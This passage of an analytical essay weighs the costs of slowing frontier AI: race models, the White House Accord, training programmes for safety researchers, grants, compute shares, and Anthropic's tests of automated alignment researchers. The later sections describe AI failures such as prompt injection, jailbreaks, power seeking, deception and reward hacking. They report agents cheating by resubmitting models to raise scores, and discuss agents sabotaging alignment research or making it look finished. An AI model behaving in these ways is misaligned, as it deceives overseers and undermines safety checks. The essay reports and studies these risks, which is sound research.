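In the one-lab case, the restrained lab gives up nearly all its capability research but delays the first arrival by only about two months (calculated from Gan's formula). Its rivals slow a little because each has only one serious competitor left. The reduction in the chance of catastrophe is 27% of what it would be if the same rule bound every lab, and it comes mostly from the restrained lab's own systems being less dangerous.

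A six-week delay would reduce the risk much less. Based on the value of a month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72% if all three labs waited, and to about 74% if only one did. In Gan's baseline, small acts of restraint don't change rivals' speed, so if only one of three equal labs waited, the first arrival would come no later.

The racing speed is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to race that fast. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the value of a month falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance to about 4%. The 69-month pace is also extreme because the model counts only the labs' stakes, not what customers lose by waiting.

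In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leading firm, so a firm that paused alone could gain no more time than its lead, and none if it had no lead. If Anthropic had a two-week lead when it began its six-week delay, at a cost of $7.2 billion, the two weeks would work out at about $190 billion per year of frontier delay.

Gan's labs choose one speed for the whole period, but the firms in their model can respond to each other at every moment, which gives restraint a better chance. Only racing is stable if the hazard is low, and only mutual pacing is stable if it is high. In between, either can last, because a firm that expects its rival to hold back has a reason to do the same. In that middle range, a public delay could matter more than its length suggests, because it could persuade rivals that restraint is possible. Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer on outside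 evaluators but has not promised to match its six-week delay.

This kind of cooperation is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. Companies already keep their best models in-house for months, so pacing may last only if outside evaluators can see those models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

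Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits could make development safer by increasing safety work, but labs in Gan's model respond by racing faster. Even if every lab raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Each company could still choose its own speed even if the accord's four promises were compulsory.

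Gan finds that the race could slow without a speed limit if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

### Whose interests a delay serves

Tech Trenches accuses Anthropic of turning a routine business risk into publicity. Outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check when training begins. Anthropic had listed the delay among the risks in its October prospectus, then presented it as safety leadership 11 days after its shares began trading, while it kept releasing products on schedule.

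Others object to the rules that the companies want. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argues that laws aimed at labs with many lawyers would let those labs write the rules and shut out newcomers. Gan's model gives this charge some support, because a common rule would preserve each company's position while raising the value of what they jointly have at stake, so a purely selfish lab could want one too.

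The delays could still be real. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His proposed law would also let regulators block his own company's training and releases, which is a lot to concede for good publicity.

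Amodei also argues that restraint can benefit a company, because people choose to work for companies with responsible practices and rivals then copy those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

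A delay counts even if the company's motive is selfish, but the motive affects who deserves credit for it and how long it is likely to last. If Anthropic would have delayed anyway to protect its weights from theft, a campaigner who had urged it to wait didn't cause the delay. A company can keep up a delay that protects its trade secrets or helps it recruit, but a delay that loses customers to a rival gets harder to defend to shareholders each week.

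Outside evaluators could settle the dispute about dates if companies showed them the training schedules. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have not given the evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

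## Training and recruiting safety researchers

Anthropic can move a hundred people to safety work because it already employs them. Most of the field has to find and train its researchers, and donors pay for much of this. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's team for recruitment and training, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The cost of a training programme is easy to add up, but it is much harder to estimate how much research it produces that nobody would have done otherwise.

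### A 2023 estimate of what training buys

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and a companion estimate for events aimed at working researchers. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work on adversarial robustness, done today by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness research aims to stop attackers from fooling a model with specially designed inputs.

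The calculation adds up each participant's research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = sum over the years of (research time × type of researcher × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Relevance is 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for research on trojans (harmful behaviours hidden in a model) and 0 for topics that the center thinks have little to do with safety. Research loses 20% of its value for every year it lies in the future. The benefit of a programme is the total value of the participants' research with the programme minus the total without it.

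The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and working for 58. The programme would lead those who become scientists to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Each participant therefore adds an average of 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme yields 58 QARYs per $1 million before discounting. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the 58 years of work are equivalent to about 2.9, and the yield falls to about 3 QARYs per $1 million.

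The table below gives the center's fully adjusted estimates for real and hypothetical programmes. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the cost of matching one year's work by a top scientist.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Cost of matching a top scientist's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, ten days for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 | $18 million |
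| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | $4.3 million |
| Funding a top PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | $2.4 million |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | $590,000 |
| Funding a top scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | $500,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | $250,000 |
| Prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | $210,000 |
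| Workshop at a conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | $26,000 |
| Social event at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | $2,900 |

The center estimated that one year of the top scientist's work comes to 84 QARYs. It assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability who switches from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which gives 100 QARYs before discounting.

### Why the results differ 6,000-fold

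The social event comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, almost entirely because it cost less per person. Atlas's budget works out to about $80,000 for each of roughly 110 students, while the social cost about $17 for each of roughly 300 guests. The benefit per person is about the same, at 0.4 QARYs for Atlas and 0.5 for the social.

The center counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes. It assumed that their research would be slightly more relevant to safety for years afterward, by around a twentieth of the value of adversarial robustness. Many guests were professors, who count ten times as much, and their research starts immediately, so discounting reduces its value only a little. One reader who went through the code was surprised that the social could be worth half a research year per guest.

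Nobody measured whether the guests changed what they worked on. The center adjusted estimates from people who knew the programmes, and it admitted that it had settled most assumptions "following a short moment of thought". It recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records with those of similar people who hadn't taken part. If the true shift in relevance were a hundredth of the assumed one, the social would yield 290 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than the stipends.

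The least certain input is how relevant each research topic is. The center thought that reasonable people could disagree about this enough to change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold, but large changes to wages, fixed costs or job prospects altered the student programmes' results by less than a factor of about three. The estimate for the social was less stable, because higher labour costs could use up its small budget and leave nothing for guests.

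The discount rate mostly affects comparisons between younger and older participants. At a 20% annual discount rate, one research year today is worth about six research years in eight years' time, when today's third-year undergraduates might finish a PhD. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, one research year today is worth less than a quarter of a research year then. The value of the same student's future research, relative to research today, differs about 26-fold between these two views.

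The estimates can still help a donor see how much a programme would have to achieve. To match paying a top scientist directly, Atlas would have needed to produce about 36 times as many QARYs. That counts heavily against Atlas as a way to buy research, although it had wider aims and its organisers were too busy to check the estimate's inputs. The 29,000 figure deserves much less weight, because it depends on an effect too small for anyone to notice. A conference also has room for only so many parties, so a donor with $1 million could not fund 190 of them and expect the same result each time.

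### What fellowships cost and where fellows go

Fellowships place newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for 12 weeks, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager. Its autumn programme lasts ten weeks and offers $5,000 a month in pay and $8,000 a month in compute, or about $30,000 per fellow before housing and staff.

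MATS has had 446 fellows over four years and says about 80% of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, including people without a job at a safety organisation. In December 2024, five months after a group of 36 finished an extended fellowship, MATS found that 61% of them were working full time on safety and 17% were not employed. A third were doing independent research and 22% were taking PhDs, but only 6% worked at technical safety organisations.

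The number of MATS alumni who would have entered the field anyway matters more than the number now working in it. In one alumni survey, 10% said the programme had brought forward their publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research skills and 30 with strengthening their résumé. MATS regards these results as an upper bound because its most successful alumni were the most likely to respond. A stronger résumé may change who gets a job without adding to the research that gets done.

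Suppose a fellowship costs $50,000 per person in total, a figure invented for illustration. If 80% of fellows go into safety work and half of those would have done so anyway, each additional researcher costs $125,000. If four in five would have done so anyway, the cost is about $310,000. AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme, may produce researchers for less. Arb Research estimated that it turns 5–10% of participants into safety researchers, at about $30,000 each. But if nobody who ignored the survey became a safety researcher, the rate would be only 1.6% and the cost about five times as high.

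Even the high figures are about a year's pay for one researcher. In the 1,000-researcher illustration, gaining a year took 250 to 563 extra people, depending on the returns exponent. Training them at $125,000 each would add $31–70 million to a cost of $300–675 million.

The large AI companies run fellowships too, but there is little good evidence about them. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an unofficial source, reports that Anthropic's pays fellows $2,100 a week and that more than 40% of them get full-time jobs. If those jobs are at Anthropic, some of the fellows may not keep working on safety.

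Few MATS alumni seem to go into capability work. A MATS staff member, commenting on Bergal's essay, said that eight alumni hold safety jobs for every one in a capability job. With 600 technical safety researchers and 11,000 staff at the leading companies, an extra capability researcher undoes about an eighteenth of what an extra safety researcher adds. The one alumnus in a capability job therefore cancels less than 1% of what the eight in safety jobs contribute. This estimate assumes that safety jobs at AI companies don't advance capabilities, which some of the essay's readers doubted.

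Past training may have done more harm. Another reader argued that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of early efforts to interest people in extinction risk, and that those efforts were probably harmful overall if the companies are counted. Bergal answered that anyone who blames the efforts for the companies should also credit them with the whole movement against catastrophic risks. She expects any such effect to be much smaller now that so much money goes into AI for other reasons.

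### How long a newcomer takes to help

The time between paying for training and getting useful research matters more as dangerous AI gets closer. Bergal says the gap between someone's first involvement and useful work is often less than a year, even for some university students. Publication rates in MATS's 2025 survey roughly fit this. Of 33 respondents from that summer's fellowships, 12 had published something, compared with 22 of 30 from the fellowships about six months earlier. For people who still need a PhD, the gap is several years.

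The table shows what a productive year costs if training costs $125,000 and the researcher then earns $300,000 a year, including while still learning.

| Years until dangerous AI | Useful after 6 months | Useful after 1 year | Useful after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $483,000 | $725,000 | Never |
| 3 | $410,000 | $513,000 | Never |
| 5 | $361,000 | $406,000 | $813,000 |
| 10 | $329,000 | $347,000 | $446,000 |

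A newcomer who needs a year to become productive costs more than twice the annual salary for each productive year if only two years are left, but the slow start barely matters if ten are left. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* similarly concludes that outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that takes until 2035. It argues that with automation by 2027, the field would lack talent more than money, because there wouldn't be time to train new researchers.

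AI systems may also improve faster than newcomers do. One reader of Bergal's essay expected about half of the people who start in the next year never to catch up with AI systems in research ability. People might still be needed to oversee AI agents, but the same reader thought that an agent could soon do that job better than a person with little background in safety. Others replied that AI tools help newcomers fill gaps in their knowledge, and that much of the field's value comes from policy and communication. The second reply is stronger, but it supports training a different mix of people. Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes, estimate that the field will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 others, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

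### Applicants without mentors

Many people want to train as safety researchers. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 program. Around 600 reached the final stage, about 120 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 applicants who had applied before.

It's hard to say how many of the rejected applicants would have done well. Across three earlier intakes, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. This suggests some rejected applicants were as good as those admitted, but MATS has no ratings for people it rejected, and mentors almost never wanted the applicants with the lowest scores. A cautious estimate of the number of good applicants lost is the 63 people on the waiting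 list. Admitting them would have made the intake about 50% larger.

More money alone wouldn't have placed them. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. Each can supervise only a few juniors before quality falls, so organisations with money to hire still choose people who need little help. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. At the 2026 ratio, training the 563 extra researchers in the illustration would take about 470 mentors, nearly half the field.

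A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job either. If the technical field keeps growing by 21% a year from about 600 people, it will add roughly 130 jobs a year, or about one for every 15 of the 2,000 research fellows. A fellow's real odds are better than that, because some people attend several programmes, some fill jobs that others have left, and the headcount omits part-time safety staff. Even so, a donor who pays for another hundred fellowships should expect far fewer than a hundred more researchers.

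BlueDot Impact, whose seven staff run introductory courses, looks far more productive. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's 7,000 students now have full-time safety jobs, and that if the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot has in effect produced nearly 100 careers. But the latest headcount of the whole field is only 1,100, so either BlueDot counts safety jobs more generously or the headcount misses many people.

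The interviews also suggest the shortage of senior people will get worse as AI takes over routine coding. Experienced engineers spot bad AI-written code that juniors often accept. Within two to five years, organisations expect to need fewer junior technical staff and more people with the judgment to choose research directions, the skill a ten-week programme is least able to teach. Experienced managers from other fields could relieve part of the shortage, and 80,000 Hours says AI safety has few of them.

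### Hiring from the capability side

An experienced capability researcher who moves to safety needs less training than a newcomer and can supervise others. Their departure can also slow capability work. But there are about 18 capability staff for every technical safety researcher, so even if nobody replaces the person who leaves, the delay is worth only about an eighteenth as much as their safety research, or less than 6%.

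The delay from recruiting a capabilities researcher into safety matters more if they are much better at capability work than at safety. Someone who does the work of ten researchers at an AI company but the work of one at a safety organisation would cause a delay worth about 55% as much as their safety research. If the company hires a replacement who is 80% as good, that falls to about 11%. The research and supervision such people would provide are usually a better reason to recruit them than the delay.

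The obstacle is pay, because AI companies can offer some employees millions of dollars a year and safety organisations can't match that. At a hypothetical $2 million a year, an experienced hire costs 2.8 times as much per productive year as the newcomer in the table who has two years left and needs one to learn. With ten years left, the ratio is 5.8. Short forecasts therefore make experienced recruits relatively more attractive. The best of them may be worth far more than the extra pay, if Larsen and colleagues were right that top researchers can do the work of 50 or 100 median ones.

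Some people will accept a large pay cut if they think the danger is serious, which is one reason to hold events like the workshop and social in the 2023 estimates. Those events, meant to change what professionals work on, had the highest estimated returns and the least evidence behind them. A company that moves its own staff, as Anthropic is doing, doesn't have to close a pay gap because it already pays their salaries, but it gives up the capability work they would have done instead.

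## Grants, computing power and automated safety researchers

A donor who can't wait for newcomers to learn the work can fund established researchers instead. The money could also buy computing power, either for those researchers or for AI systems that do some of the research.

### Recent grant rounds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads one of the larger open funds for alignment research. The fund awarded just over £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries in its first round, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

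At $1.30 to the pound, the round was worth about $35 million, or 117 years of work at the earlier illustration's $300,000 a year. For a field of 1,000 researchers with four years left, that much work would gain about six weeks at a returns exponent of 1 and about three weeks at 0.5. The price is $300 million to $600 million per year gained if none of the work would have been done without a grant, and double that if half of it would have been. The fund may be less likely than most to pay for work that would have happened anyway, because it looks for people outside the field, in disciplines from computer science to cognitive science. Established scientists probably also need less supervision than new fellows, and supervisors are scarce.

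In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of grants for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Private donors gave far more. Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 alone were about ten times the size of the British round. When the Alignment Project opened in 2025, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", according to the technology news site DIGIT. Expected giving has roughly tripled since then, and both funders and researchers now complain more about a lack of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic's alignment team has many more exciting research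 directions than researchers to pursue them.

### What safety is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. Gilson (2026) explains his method. American regulators generally value a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $86,000 the economy produces per person each year.

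How much the country should spend depends on how large the risk is, how soon it could arrive and how much spending would reduce it. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied these factors. Optimal spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP and exceeded 20% in some simulations. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending didn't reduce it. Jones concludes that the country should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He compares this with the pandemic, when by his estimate the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to slow a disease that killed around 0.3% of those infected.

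There are about 340 million Americans, so by this measure spending $310 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that they all die by about one in 11,000. The measure applies equally to delay. A year's delay that cost $500 billion, the figure the 2024 forum essay implies, would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by one in 6,800.

It also doesn't show that the field could use the money. At $300,000 per researcher, $310 billion would pay for about a million people, more than 900 times the current headcount.

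*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compared Jones's range with global safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024. The spending figure is probably too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed more, but the gap is enormous either way.

A reader objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, save a life for about $5,000. Jones's calculation uses $10 million, which is 2,000 times as much. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use the official value and count only American lives. This is a fair defence of Jones, but a private donor can give anywhere and should care about the cheaper option.

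For such a donor, the $675 million that buys a year of extra research at an exponent of 0.5 could instead save 135,000 lives. To save as many in expectation, the extra year would have to lower the chance that all eight billion people die by about one in 59,000. On the bell curve used earlier, a year of margin raises the chance of finishing the research in time by 13 percentage points, so the research would be the better buy even if only one failure in 7,000 killed everyone. The objection means that safety research must achieve much more to be worth funding, but it doesn't rule out funding it at today's prices. It also doesn't justify spending $310 billion on charities, because at $5,000 a life that would save 62 million people a year, about as many as die worldwide from all causes.

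### The compute that companies set aside

Grantmakers can supply little compute compared with the leading companies. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about an hour and a half.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The pledge excluded later purchases, so its share of OpenAI's total compute shrinks as the company buys more chips. If the total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 1.25% of the total by 2027.

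The superalignment team, which was to do this work, no longer exists. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had also disbanded the team's successor, Mission Alignment, after 16 months, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a critical history of the company. We can't infer from this how much compute alignment researchers received, and other teams at OpenAI may do similar work.

In August 2026, OpenAI began monitoring its riskiest work more closely, which adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this is not 20% of the company's chips, budget or researchers. If the monitored work used half of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. This spending makes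 current models safer to run but pays for little research, so it gains little time in the deadline model.

Anthropic's figure is closer to what a donor would want to know. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, according to company figures in Gan's paper. Paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of its compute spending. If the rest went to research, safety work took about 4% of the total, or $1.5–1.8 billion a year at the company's recent spending rate. That would be nearly as much as all grantmakers together expected to give in 2026. The true amount is probably lower because Anthropic also uses compute internally for purposes other than research. The week may also not have been typical.

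Gan's model gives a rough idea of what a larger share would buy. Relative to a lab that spends 5% of all its compute on safety,

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute only doubles it. The costs in the table are for a lab that spends $40 billion a year on compute, roughly Anthropic's recent rate.

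| Safety share of all compute | Extra safety learning per year | Extra compute cost per year | Price per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 months | $2 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 18% | 5.5 months | $5.3 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 20% | 6 months | $6 billion | $12 billion |

The 18% row corresponds to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In Gan's starting split, capability and safety research together use 55% of compute, and a third of that is about 18%.

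These prices are 6 to 40 times the cost of gaining a year by hiring researchers in the earlier illustration. The comparison makes compute look too expensive relative to hiring, because the illustration left out the chips that new researchers would use. Gan also assumed the returns instead of measuring them, and the gain would stay within one company unless it published the results. But the table suggests that a company that spends billions more on safety compute, regardless of who gives up the chips, may gain only a few months a year unless its researchers find better ways to use them.

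### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

Researchers at Anthropic have been testing one such use, letting AI agents do alignment research. In the first experiment, Wen and colleagues gave agents an open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in five days, while two human experts recovered 23% in seven, according to *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, an unofficial summary. The effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

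In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader test, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, on ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. They first posted the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the newer title describes it better.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
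| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the text it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when a user applies pressure |
| Hallucination | Adds claims that its source doesn't support |
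| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the literature. Each agent proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. It then saw the scores, shared them with the other agents and tried again. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

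gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

On one hallucination benchmark the model started at 0.577, so reaching 0.8 would have closed just over half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once, and a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

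Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best method for each failure closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. Most gains carried over to simulated adversarial conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The 28 human researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

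Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the humans submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raises it. The strongest researchers at the leading companies, with more time and more to gain, might have done better.

On deception, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic's chart makes the difference look especially large, at 85% of the gap closed for Claude against 20% for humans, because it compares the average of the best method from each of several runs with the average of the human proposals.

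The difference in price is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Training and scoring 150 methods might take another 150 hours on a chip, which would cost $600 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. A single idea from a human researcher could cost $1,200 before testing.

### What the agents still needed from people

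Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because every run began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

The choice of benchmarks mattered far more. When the agents worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection, they closed 71% of the gap on it. They closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark, and on a third the model got worse, widening the gap by 12%. In a similar test on jailbreaks, the agents made almost no gains on benchmarks other than the one they worked against. Somebody therefore has to choose several good benchmarks before the cheap agents are worth running.

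More searching also seemed to add little after a while. In a check on prompt injection, the best method gained 6.6 points in simulated conversations and a middling one gained 6.2. On deception, the best method did no better than a middling one. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of the two failures, and they treat the pattern as an open question. If it holds, the first gains on a known failure are cheap, but the marginal cost of further progress rises steeply.

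Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the trained models followed instructions less accurately in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten drops passed the statistical check because it could detect only very large ones.

A monitor also flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from a flagged attempt. They expect more determined cheating to be harder to catch.

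The test closest to real use had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The best set had about 2,400 examples. However, the agent optimized directly for the audit of ten failures that Chen and colleagues used to score it, while Anthropic trains its released models to avoid many other problems.

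### The price of a year if agents do part of the work

In the 1,000-researcher illustration, agents could provide the extra year by taking over some of the existing work. If they take over a fifth of it and the 200 people who did it move to the remaining work, the number of people on that work rises by 25%, from 800 to 1,000. That is enough to gain the year at an exponent of 1.

The table assumes that a researcher works 2,000 hours a year. Its last two columns give the cost of agents at $4 an hour, the first if one agent-hour replaces one researcher-hour and the second if it takes ten agent-hours to do so.

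| Returns exponent | Work agents must take over | Cost of hiring instead | Agents, 1 hour for 1 | Agents, 10 hours for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $300 million | $6 million | $64 million |
| 0.75 | 26% | $416 million | $8 million | $82 million |
| 0.5 | 36% | $675 million | $12 million | $115 million |
| 0.25 | 59% | $1.73 billion | $19 million | $189 million |

Even the costs in the last column are far below the cost of hiring. They leave out the chips for experiments and the time people spend checking the results. If checking took a quarter of the time the agents saved, the agents would have to take over 27% of the work at an exponent of 1, and 48% at an exponent of 0.5.

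The share of work that agents can do well therefore matters much more than their hourly price. If they can do only 10% of it well, the gain over the four years is about five months at an exponent of 1 and less than three months at 0.5, however much a donor spends on them.

Experiments may also get more expensive. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because they trained small models for half an hour at a time. They expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test would need many long runs. Alignment research could then advance more slowly than capability research, which gets feedback more easily. Gan's high prices for safety compute may be a better guide to these longer experiments than $4 an hour.

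### Problems without a score

All ten failures had public benchmarks. Other failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark, and much of alignment research has no agreed measure of success. Researchers have no benchmark for checking whether an argument for a future system's safety is sound.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why this could be dangerous as well as slow. They consider a plan in which AI agents help align their more capable successors. The agents might sabotage the work, or they and their human colleagues might fail to find a solution. Even if neither happens, the research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, because many of the tasks are vague and hard to supervise. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next system was safe.

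In the deadline model, that error is worse than a late finish, because a company that knows its safety research is unfinished can still delay its next system, while one that wrongly thinks it has finished has no reason to. If agents made the research appear to finish a year earlier without actually finishing it any sooner, that year would have a negative value.

*Can we safely automate alignment research*, a forum essay, suggests using AI agents on measurable work that would make the rest of the research easier to check. For example, they could test ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, or to detect models that hide their aims. If that succeeded, people could safely hand over more of the research. That would still require people who can tell whether the new checks work, and for now those people come from the same small group of experienced researchers that the fellowships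 and grantmakers are short of.

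## One computing budget for safety and capability research

Human researchers and AI agents both need chips for their experiments. A company that gives safety research more chips has to take them from its customers or from capability research, and taking them from capability research also delays its next models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares the two sources by the services that customers lose.

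### Three uses for the same chips

The model covers one AI company over the same takeoff period as Gan's race model, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, the company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so a constant share is a growing number of chips.

The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. It also rises as the models improve, because they do part of the research. With the same chips, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

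As in the race model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a system of outside risk assessors reduces the chance to about 40%. The project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to align.

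### Hazard and safety knowledge

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its monthly hazard is

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−S)

State risk is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger model, per unit of capability gained. A slower company spends more months at each level of capability, which adds state risk. It still has to take the same steps, so slowing down changes step risk only by giving the stock of safety knowledge, S, more time to grow.

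Each addition to S cuts all later hazard by the same proportion. With 5% of compute going to safety research, S grows by about 0.086 a month, so eight months of ordinary safety work halve the danger of everything that follows. The chance of catastrophe follows from the cumulative hazard, H:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and a 40% chance to about 0.51.

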